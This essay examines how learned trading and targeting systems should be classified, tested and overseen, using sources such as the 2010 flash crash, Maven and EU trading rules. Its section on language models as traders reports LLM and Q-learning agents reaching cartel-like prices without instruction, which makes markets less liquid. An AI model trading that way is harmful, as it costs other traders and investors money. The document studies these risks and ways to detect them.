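Here *α* is the weight on the latest result, and *ρ*, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. At first the program often picks orders at random. Over time it does so less and increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices.

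Dou and colleagues found that such programs can reach collusive profits in two ways. One is a **price-trigger strategy**, in which the programs trade cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then switch to aggressive trading. In the example, the price rises by €1.20 when both programs trade cautiously and by €1.50 when one trades aggressively. If there is little random trading, last period's price shows which of these happened.

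The programs learn this strategy without anyone writing it into them. Early on, they learn to trade aggressively because that is profitable against opponents who trade at random. Once they all do it, profits fall to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that smaller orders earn more after a moderate price movement. Smaller orders also keep the next price movement moderate, which reinforces the pattern. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated profit, so the programs return to it. This has the same effect as a punishment for deviating from the pattern, although the programs have no concept of punishment.

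The second way is **over-pruning**, which happens when random trading is heavy. Suppose both programs buy 8,000 shares and noise traders happen to buy 10,000. The price rises by €2.60, which is more than the extra value, and each program loses €1,600. If the noise traders instead sell 10,000, each program makes €14,400. The average of the two results, €6,400, is the correct value of an 8,000-share order. But a program that has the unlucky loss first may cut its estimate of that value sharply and stop placing such orders, so it gets no further results to correct the estimate. A lucky profit does less lasting damage because the program keeps placing orders of that size, and their results eventually correct the estimate.

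This bias affects large orders most. If the programs traded 6,000 shares each with the same unlucky noise, they would still make €1,200. Both programs therefore come to trade too cautiously, and each profits because the other does too. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity". In their simulations, both mechanisms make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate, which harms other traders.

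The two arise under different conditions, though. Price-trigger collusion requires that there be little random trading and that many investors ignore news about value, and it grows stronger when the programs put more weight on future profits. Over-pruning gets worse with more random trading and hardly depends on the weight put on future profits. A regulator who tried to reduce one by changing the amount of random trading could increase the other.

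### How much of this would happen in a real market

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues says there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues use the word for the result, which is profits above the competitive level that come from trading less aggressively. They accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. The dispute matters legally because competition law focuses on agreements, but the choice of definition doesn't change how much a pension fund loses by trading at a worse price.

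Over-pruning should also be fragile. In the example, a firm that tried 9,000 shares against a cautious rival would earn €900 more and face no retaliation. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this with Q-learning traders. The traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, but when Tran and Yu made one of them trade more aggressively for a period, the other didn't react. The more aggressive trader gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. In a real market, a competitor that experimented would probably discover this gain eventually.

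Better learning methods may remove the bias too. Tran and Yu found that it disappeared when traders also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed. Dou and colleagues had warned that methods like this require accurate knowledge of how the market works, which a real trading firm may not have.

These results don't refute the price-trigger mechanism. Tran and Yu's basic trading market contains noise traders and a market maker, but not the large group of investors who ignore news about value. Without that group, Dou and colleagues' theory rules out price-trigger collusion. It is harder to say how many real markets meet the theory's conditions. The simulations' baseline has only two informed traders, and collusion weakens as their number grows.

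Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They defend using simulation partly on the ground that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before letting them trade with real money. The results are therefore relevant to what a firm might produce in its own simulations, but they don't show how common such collusion is on actual exchanges.

### Language models as traders

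Firms have begun to use agents built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, to set prices and trade. Researchers had earlier reported that such agents kept prices above the competitive level in experiments. Tran and Yu's October 2026 study tests this more carefully by examining how agents respond to a rival as well as what they earn.

The central step is to copy a running simulated market and, in one copy, force an agent to depart from its usual behaviour for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10%. In the other copy, the agent continues as before. Both copies use the same random numbers, so any later difference in the rival's behaviour almost certainly comes from the price cut. The rival is enforcing a cartel only if it responds more strongly than an ordinary profit-seeking competitor would and its response makes the cut unprofitable.

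Tran and Yu also changed the amount of random trading. A genuine strategy, competitive or collusive, should adjust to this, so its score on their collusion index should stay the same. The index is 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel. For two traders who each order a fixed multiple *b* of the asset's value, the index is

4 × (1 − 1.41*b* / *s*)

where *s* is the amount of random trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. If *b* is 1, the index is about −1.7 when *s* is 1, which looks like fierce competition, and about 1.2 when *s* is 2, which looks like a cartel. The traders' rule is identical in both cases.

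Something like this happened with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. In the market with more random trading, it learned to order exactly the value stated in its instructions. The two copies scored 1.18 and earned about 15% more than competing traders would, but neither reacted when the other traded more. The model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader, so it couldn't have been cooperating with anyone.

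Models that had received no training in the game varied widely. Qwen3-8B largely ignored increases in random trading, so its score rose from −5.10 to 1.37 as they occurred. GPT-5.4-nano looked like a cartel member in both markets but didn't punish a rival for trading more. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The instructions never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment.

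In a separate pricing game, what Qwen3-0.6B learned depended heavily on its training partner. When it trained against its own copies, it learned to charge a fixed markup near the competitive level. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, but not to respond to price cuts. Against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each agent with its own copy, the agents from the last two kinds of training could earn the same cartel-like profits. Only those trained against the undercutting rival could make a price cut unprofitable, and they did so in just four of nine training runs.

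A compliance officer couldn't tell these agents apart by their profits alone. She couldn't rely on their written explanations either, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Of the nine models without training in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and two of its eight sessions ended in cartel-like results.

The study is good evidence against treating high profits as proof of a cartel. It is weaker evidence about the agents a large trading firm might build, because the models Tran and Yu trained were small and their markets were very simple. The rules of a market can also matter more than the traders' sophistication. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but couldn't trade at a loss, made the market nearly as efficient as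 human traders did.

### Predictability and testing

Learning makes a system harder to test mainly because nobody can read a learned rule and work out what it will do. An Aegis rule with four yes-or-no conditions has 16 combinations of answers, and the ship should fire in just one of them. A tester can try all 16, then check values just above and below the limits for speed and distance. A program that has learned to recognise ships in black-and-white pictures, each 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, could receive 2 to the power of 10,000 different pictures, so a tester can only try a sample.

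A sample supports conclusions only about cases like those in it. A classifier that makes no mistakes on thousands of randomly chosen pictures may still fail in fog, or against an enemy who paints his ships differently. Training has the same limitation. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into an agent's training, it learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like the ones they had chosen. An armed force that trains a drone to break off when civilians appear in a village street should test whether it also breaks off in a market or on a beach.

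Whether a system's rules were written or learned is still only a rough guide to how predictable it is. A programmer can read every line of their own chess program and be unable to guess its next move, and anyone can predict a program that has learned to forecast the average. The British doctrine of 2011 came close to a better test when it distinguished systems whose individual actions people could predict from those whose actions they couldn't. It used this distinction to decide whether a weapon was autonomous, but the distinction is more useful for deciding how much testing the weapon needs.

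If a system keeps learning after approval, the version in use is no longer the version that passed the test. Freezing the software after training avoids this problem, but a frozen trading agent may do badly when the market changes, and a frozen drone classifier may fail to recognize a new engine. Most firms and armed forces will therefore need to retrain their systems from time to time.

ESMA says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after certain changes, including retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a weekly recalibration made an algorithm's average order 1% larger each time, no single change would attract much attention, but after a year the average order would be 68% larger. A firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well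 as with the previous week's.

Weapons reviewers also can tell whether changes to an approved weapon's algorithms require a new senior review only if someone has kept the earlier version and its test results.

Tests of trading agents also have to include other traders. An agent that behaves well alone in a simulator may behave differently against a rival that undercuts or copies it. A firm could adapt Tran and Yu's method by running two copies of its simulated market, making one participant trade more aggressively in one of them, and comparing what its own agent does in each. The compliance officer should record which kinds of rival the agent met in training and testing, because its response to any other kind is largely a guess.

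## Judging connected systems as a whole

A trading agent deals with rival traders, but it also exchanges data and orders with other programs in its own firm. A compliance officer can classify each of those programs correctly and still miss that together they buy and sell without anyone deciding to.

Suppose a firm has three tools. A model lists shares that look cheap, and a dealer reads the list. An order tool turns lists of shares into draft orders for a trader to accept. An execution algorithm carries out the orders she accepts. The officer records the model and the order tool as decision aids, and the algorithm as autonomous only in how it buys. Then a programmer saves the dealer typing by sending the model's list straight to the order tool. To avoid accepting orders one by one, the trader asks for a setting that lets her accept the whole day's orders at nine o'clock. By ten, the firm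 is buying shares that nobody has chosen, although the model and the algorithm haven't changed.

A targeting chain can change in the same way. One program labels vehicles, another ranks them, and a gun fires at the targets an officer approves. If a busy officer sets the console to approve every target with a score above 90%, the gun fires at those targets without her deciding on each one.

### Drawing the boundary and timing the handovers

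A reviewer should start from one action, such as a single purchase or strike, and trace it back until she reaches a person who decided on that action. Everything in between belongs to the system, whoever built or owns it. In the trading example, she would trace the purchase back through the algorithm and the order tool to the model without finding such a person. The trader's approval at nine wasn't a decision on this purchase, which didn't exist yet. The firm therefore has one system that decides what to buy and buys it.

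Next, the reviewer lists the handovers, where one part's output becomes another's input. For each, she records what passes, how soon the next part acts on it and who can intervene. She should also record what information is lost, such as a classifier's 70% probability when it passes on only the label "Shahed".

She then works out whether a person could change the outcome at each handover. That is possible only if

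time to notice + time to check + time to act < time before the next step takes effect

A trader who needs 20 seconds to notice a bad draft order, 40 to check it and 5 to cancel it can stop it if draft orders wait in a queue for ten minutes, but not if the next program collects them after a fifth of a second. The reviewer can measure these times by sending a harmless test item through the chain without warning and asking staff to stop it.

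The chain is a decision aid if it stops at some handover until a person approves the action. If it continues without approval, it is autonomous, and the timing shows whether a person's supervision could work. If an approver catches almost none of the planted errors, the reviewer should continue the trace past that approval to find which part determines the action, and test that part as if it acted alone.

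### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of connected trading programs began with an ordinary sale. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by CFTC and SEC staff, reconstructs the failure.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it already owned against a fall. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume "without regard to price or time". The program had no minimum price, unlike the order in the earlier example, where the trader had set a minimum of €9.80. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, told the Senate that clients choose a program's settings from a menu and click "OK".

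High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought some of the first contracts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used the exchange's records to count 16 such accounts among the 15,422 that traded the contract that day. Together, the 16 rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they soon sold what they had bought. Each resale added to the volume, and the sell program's formula made it sell faster as volume rose, whether a new investor was buying or two fast traders were passing a contract between them.

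Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 futures contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The futures price had dropped 5.1% in about 13 minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

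Some shares kept falling because their drop had set off stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically once its price reaches a set point, and few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

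CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, urged regulators to abolish "stub quotes", which had let valuable shares sell for a penny. A stub quote is a placeholder that a firm posts far from the market price, expecting nobody to trade at it. An investor who sets a stop-loss order expects to sell near her trigger price. Both are harmless on an ordinary day, but when every other buyer has gone, the exchange's software matches the investor's order with the stub quote.

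The table lists the main handovers.

| Handover | Could a person have changed the outcome in time? |
|---|---|
| Fund group to sell program | Yes, by setting a minimum price or cancelling the sale |
| Sell program to high-frequency traders | Not order by order |
| Futures market to stock market | Rarely, because programs linked the prices within seconds |
| Falling share to stop-loss order | Only by cancelling the order beforehand |
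| Price limit to trading pause | No, the exchange's software acted alone |

The fund group presumably had about 13 minutes to cancel, roughly as long as Citigroup's trader took in 2022. But its staff would have needed to recognise that their own sale was contributing to the fall. The owner of a stop-loss order had less chance to cancel, since her shares could lose most of their value before she looked at a screen.

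### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the attention given to the sell program. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, that the sale was a legitimate hedge, and that market sentiment was already poor. In the last three and a half minutes of the fall, when prices dropped most steeply, the program made less than 5% of all sales. It also sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again.

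These figures are compatible with the regulators' account. The staff found that the program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, which leaves 40,000, or 53%, for the recovery. A program with a 9% target could account for less than 5% of trading because it used the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's trading is only 4.5% of the later minute's.

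A share of volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price, because much of the volume came from traders who bought and sold the same contracts within minutes. The program only sold, and its 35,000 contracts were far more than the high-frequency traders would hold. The 179 ordinary market makers in Kirilenko and colleagues' data never held more than about half the high-frequency traders' maximum. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they wanted lower prices.

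CME is right, though, that the program wasn't the only seller. The program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average during the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the investors who were mainly selling that day often sold more than 5,000 a minute together, and 10,000 to 20,000 around the lowest point. Without those sales, the program might have done little harm.

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders had caused the crash by changing how they traded. They modelled how these traders' holdings changed each second in response to prices over the previous 20 seconds, then checked whether that relationship changed during the fall. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant, although a modest change could go undetected in 13 minutes of data. On the three preceding days, the same traders had also tended to buy when prices rose and sell when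 they fell, and to take the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could.

In a calm market, this behaviour speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May it removed buyers' remaining orders just as other sellers needed them. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. A regulator who had tested one of their programs on 5 May could have approved it with good reason, and it would have behaved much the same the next day. The Knight Capital failure of 2012 was different because one broker's faulty software caused the losses.

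The dispute continued after 2010. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and manipulation, including the use of programs that placed large orders he planned to cancel, according to Encyclopedia.pub. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had both concluded that the futures market didn't cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2010 findings, in which a sale of futures set off the whole sequence, and CME has an obvious interest in clearing the futures market.

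### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a control that stops trading in a market or a single share when its price moves too far. CME treated a move of more than six index points in the E-mini, about half a per cent of the price, as excessive. The published version of *The Flash Crash* explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but that the exchange executed none. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it did at the start of each day.

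Pre-trade controls check one order at a time. The fund group's orders were fairly small and came from a legitimate client, so little about them would have triggered a block. A circuit breaker responds to the price of the whole market, so it can work even if nobody knows which program started the fall, or if every program is doing what its owner intended.

CME Group's testimony after the crash included evidence that the pause had worked. Futures and shares had fallen almost together until the pause. The futures then stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such control, kept falling steeply. This comparison is more informative than the recovery alone. But it covers only one event, and futures prices normally move before share prices, so shares might have recovered later than futures whatever caused the recovery.

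Five seconds is too short for most people to find out what is happening, let alone decide what to do. The pause helped by giving buy orders, many probably from other programs, time to accumulate. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by auctions, because they stop traders from racing to sell ahead of one another.

Longer trading halts can let people take part in the decision again. Schapiro (2010), then SEC chair, told the Senate that the agency was working with exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. Under the trial that followed, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A trader who needs 65 seconds to notice, check and cancel an order could do so four times during the halt.

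Circuit breakers can also move a problem to another market, because a pause in one market leaves linked markets running. CME therefore asked for the same price limits across shares and the futures and options based on them. The rules introduced after 2010 didn't adequately protect investors on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds moved far from the value of the shares they held.

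An armed force could put a similar control on a targeting chain. For example, if the number of strikes approved in an hour suddenly doubled, headquarters might suspend new ones until a commander had found out why. The control would have to exempt self-defence, since incoming missiles would not stop during a pause and a strike, unlike a trade, cannot be cancelled afterwards.

### What Maven joins together

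Maven Smart System is probably the chain that most needs such scrutiny. The US military uses it to find targets and choose how to strike them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. Google, the original partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir turned the project into a much larger platform.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes public demonstrations in which Palantir's Maven receives data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Maven draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a munition and an aircraft or other platform for each target.

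Users can also follow what happens afterwards without switching systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, which *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) also reports.

Replacing separate systems with a connected one removes handovers between people. An analyst who copies coordinates from one screen to another may mistype them, but she may also notice that they fall on a hospital. Software that transfers the coordinates automatically prevents the typing errors but also removes her chance to notice the hospital. The replacement can also remove independent evidence. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all look at the same Maven screen, an error on it can mislead all three, so their approvals are not independent checks.

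Most published figures on Maven's speed are second-hand reports of claims by officials or the supplier. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Maven also reportedly helped US forces process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

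These figures imply very different amounts of time for each target. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. If 20 people were always on duty while a headquarters processed 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend almost 29 minutes on each. Nobody has said that 20 people handled the Iranian targets, and processing a target needn't mean striking it. Someone assessing the system would need the actual staffing numbers and the logs for each handover to tell which estimate is closer.

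Maven has also spread quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in the spring of 2026, and by September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them may never handle a target, because the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgets. The name "Maven" therefore covers too much to define a system boundary. A reviewer should trace one strike and include only the functions that affected it.

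Some intelligence may now reach commanders before any analyst has seen it. In an article carried by SoylentNews, a discussion site, Whitworth said that Maven would start sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026. If the plan went ahead, the commander receiving a report would be the first person who could catch an error in it.

### The network of AI agents

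On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will connect AI agents with military users. Its first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and South America.

*Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders structured options within seconds. Pentagon officials promise testing and oversight, and Stanley says human judgment will remain "at the center of every targeting decision".

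MeriTalk also describes people as keeping "supervisory roles", which is less reassuring because a supervisor may be in the loop or only on it. A reviewer should therefore ask what happens when nobody responds to an option the system proposes.

Even if a commander must approve every strike, agents will do much of the selection as they pass work to one another. Suppose one agent picks relevant reports, another identifies targets, a third ranks them and a fourth proposes weapons. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and no agent corrects another, all four will be right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for each agent even though nearly one in five options contained a mistake.

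The commander can reject the options she is shown, but she can't choose a good one that the second agent left out. She may also have no time to check how the agents reached their answer. According to the announcement, the tool will produce options within seconds, but that doesn't determine how long she will have to judge them. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A simple safeguard would be to keep the options each agent discards so that staff can regularly examine a sample.

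### Should the kill chain count as a weapon?

CSIS argues that US policy assesses the wrong part of a connected system for autonomy. Directive 3000.09's test is whether something can select and engage targets by itself, and people usually apply it to a drone or missile. But a drone may just fly where other software sends it. If that software combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and decides when to strike, then the software is what selects and engages targets.

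CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can do both by itself, whether it is inside a munition or "running as the software that commands one and directs the force". Testing only the munition would leave out the software that makes the lethal decision. CSIS adds that the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems themselves to be controllable.

This is a sensible reading of the directive's test, because moving a targeting program from a missile to a server doesn't give anyone an extra chance to stop the strike. The proposal would also close a loophole. Without it, a manufacturer could put all the decisions in a headquarters program and sell a drone that only carries them out.

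Judging connected systems as a whole wouldn't make today's Maven an autonomous weapon, as long as people really decide on each strike. CSIS describes Maven as an intelligence and targeting tool that doesn't yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time, but CSIS expects software to run the whole chain "eventually". CSIS compares Maven with Ukraine's Delta, which takes in data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors. A US Army secretary praised Delta for putting every drone, sensor and shooting platform on one network. Even in Ukraine, a typical strike by one small drone still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

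CSIS goes further elsewhere, saying the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, since a bomber can't take off without fuel. The narrower definition is much more useful because it keeps the directive's requirement that a system select and engage targets. CSIS wants the United States to build such systems faster, with the software covered by the rules.

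### Control spread across the targeting process

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, also looks beyond the weapon, but emphasises the people in the chain. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than 50 practitioners. She describes human control as spread across a six-phase planning process, with a soldier's decision to fire as only one part of it.

In a NATO operation, the member states' representatives first approve broad sets of targets and set limits. The commander turns their aims into specific tasks. Staff then analyse possible targets, vet the intelligence, check that an attack would be lawful and useful, nominate targets and rank them by priority. Later phases match a weapon to each target, plan and carry out the attack, and assess it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of targeting work. She therefore wants the debate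 to be about "autonomous targeting" rather than autonomous weapons.

This helps explain how a homing missile can be under close human control after it has left its operator's sight. It also shows that people can lose control long before anyone fires, if software takes over the vetting. An officer may still press the button, but a colleague no longer questions the evidence first. Ekelhof doesn't think this loss of control is inevitable, because better information could also give people more control.

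Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is more doubtful. She argues that people and software increasingly share decision-making, and that adding a person at the end may be "ornamental". Focusing on that person also distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

Ekelhof and Bode agree that a reviewer should examine the whole process. They differ mainly in how much the number of people involved reassures them. Early decisions can rule out whole classes of targets, which no soldier at the end of the chain could do as reliably. But if a program mistakes a particular lorry for a rocket launcher, the minister who approved attacks on launchers can't correct it. Only people who see evidence about that lorry in time to act on it can. A reviewer should count those people separately from everyone who approved the campaign, the target list or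 the rules.

### Does a wide boundary make everything autonomous?

A critic could object that a reviewer who keeps widening the boundary of the system under review will always find autonomy. No one behind the 15,422 accounts in the E-mini market decided what the price should be at 2:45. The same is true of any large market on any day, so calling the market autonomous wouldn't help a regulator. The broader of CSIS's two descriptions has the same weakness.

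A wide boundary can also mean that nothing counts as autonomous, because every weapon has people somewhere behind it. A government could say that a gun that fires by itself is under human control because ministers had approved the war.

Tracing back from a single action avoids both results. When the gun fires, no one has decided on that shot, so the gun is autonomous whatever the ministers approved. The fuel program affects whether a bomber can fly, but if an officer later decides on the strike, the program doesn't make the strike autonomous. The flash crash consisted of many thousands of trades, each to be traced separately, and the exchange could stop them without classifying the market.

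The method still requires judgement, and two reviewers may disagree about whether approving six tanks together amounts to deciding on each one. But they can at least identify the action, the person and the time she had to decide, and argue about those facts instead of about how far "the system" extends.

The critic also worries that no one is accountable for a chain with many contributors. The flash crash gives this worry some support. The fund group could say it had made a lawful hedge, the high-frequency traders that they had traded as usual, and the small investors that they had only tried to limit their losses.

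But someone can be responsible for a chain without having built its parts. CME didn't write the sell program, yet it could stop every program that traded the contract. An armed force could likewise let one officer suspend a targeting chain, and require her agreement before anyone connects a new part. Each handover would still need its own named person, because the officer in charge can't check every label and coordinate.

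The timing test should apply to her as well, because her authority would mean little if she learned of problems too late. If a chain produces 1,000 recommendations an hour and she receives an hourly summary, a fault could affect 1,000 recommendations before she knows about it.

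## Duties, responsibility and treaty rules that depend on the classification

The rules for a targeting chain depend on how the armed force has classified it, so an officer who can suspend the chain needs to know its classification. A trading firm's duties also depend on classification, but EU trading law and US weapons policy treat human involvement differently. On ESMA's reading of EU law, a tool remains regulated even if a trader's approval is required, whereas US Directive 3000.09 doesn't class a weapon as autonomous if an operator chooses its targets.

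| | EU algorithmic trading | Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a system in the class | Software sets any parameter of an order except the venue | The weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention |
| Effect of a person's approval | None, on ESMA's reading | Keeps the weapon out, if the operator selects the targets |
| Software that chooses only the timing | In the class | Outside the class |
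| Main consequence | Permanent controls and yearly checks | Two senior reviews, unless an exemption applies |

The EU can use a broad classification because the duties attached to it are mostly technical controls, which a firm can build once and apply to millions of orders. A senior review, by contrast, takes up the time of three top Pentagon officials twice for each weapon. If it covered every missile whose software determines when to fire, those officials would have little time for other work.

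EU rules are meant to keep bad orders out of the market, whoever approved them. Under the US directive, it matters a great deal whether a person chose the target, because the directive is meant to preserve human judgment over the use of force.

### Ways to stay below the line

To avoid the EU duties, a trading firm has to make its software do less. For example, it can leave the order form blank so that the trader types every price and quantity. But people make typing errors, as Citigroup's trader did in 2022, so a rule against erroneous orders gives some firms a reason to choose a design that produces more of them. Large firms have little to gain from this because they almost certainly run other algorithms that bring them under the rules, but a small fund manager with a single tool has more to gain. The small manager could also send its orders to a broker and let the broker's algorithm work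 out the details. This does little harm, because the broker then has the duties and is usually better equipped to meet them.

Under the EU approach, a firm also has the same duties whether a trader approves every order a program proposes or the program trades alone. The firm will therefore keep paying the trader only if she prevents enough losses to cover her salary. This discourages approvals that exist only for show, but it may also lead firms to remove some careful traders.

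Weapons makers have the opposite incentive, because a drone can avoid senior review if the manufacturer removes its autonomous mode and requires an operator to select each target. This is an improvement if the operator studies the targets. But if the software proposes 60 targets in ten minutes, she has ten seconds for each, and the three senior officials who would have reviewed the design may never see it. The directive still requires testing and appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't specify how much attention an operator must give a target to count as having selected it.

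A manufacturer can also describe a wide search as an attack on a "specific target group", or move target selection into headquarters software that isn't part of the weapon. The US incentive is probably the more dangerous of the two, because adding a button is cheap and makes the weapon look safer. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by exempting a weapon only if its operators catch most planted errors in realistic exercises.

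A system's label can also affect how quickly it reaches troops. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review. A supplier of microphones and gun turrets would therefore have a reason to present them as separate products. Hegseth also tells the services not to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Connecting the microphones to a turret that can fire by itself should count as such a change.

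### What a trading firm has to do

The EU sets out firms' detailed duties in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the final version of the technical standard RTS 6. A firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch, and the firm must set limits for the first period of live trading, for example on the number of shares the algorithm trades and the value of its orders.

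Every order then has to pass pre-trade controls on its price, value and volume. Suppose a firm limits each order from its volume-participation algorithm to €50,000. A normal order for 250 shares at €10.02 is worth €2,505 and passes. If a fault adds two zeros to the quantity, the order is worth €250,500 and the control blocks it. Another control counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

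The firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue, which regulators call "kill functionality". Cancelling orders can't reverse completed trades, so the firm must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

Each year, the firm's risk managers assess its algorithms and controls and write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message volume the firm handled in the previous six months. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for these duties, so it needs enough access and expertise to test the software.

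These duties are specific enough for an inspector to check. For example, she can ask to see the €50,000 limit, then send a test order above it to confirm that the system blocks it. But the duties don't prevent every loss, and a firm can complete the paperwork and still miss a fault.

### Knight Capital and the American rule

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with access to an exchange and covers every order they send, whether a person or a program created it. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, shows what the rule requires.

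Knight's router SMARS received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. In July 2012 Knight updated it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker in an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg was supposed to send child orders until they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. Without a working count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

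A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg.

While handling 212 small customer orders for Knight, SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

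Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They had the authority to act but didn't understand the fault, and Knight had no procedures to guide them.

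The market access rule requires a broker to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. The broker must control these safeguards itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main tool for monitoring positions relied on people watching a screen and sent no automatic alerts. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million.

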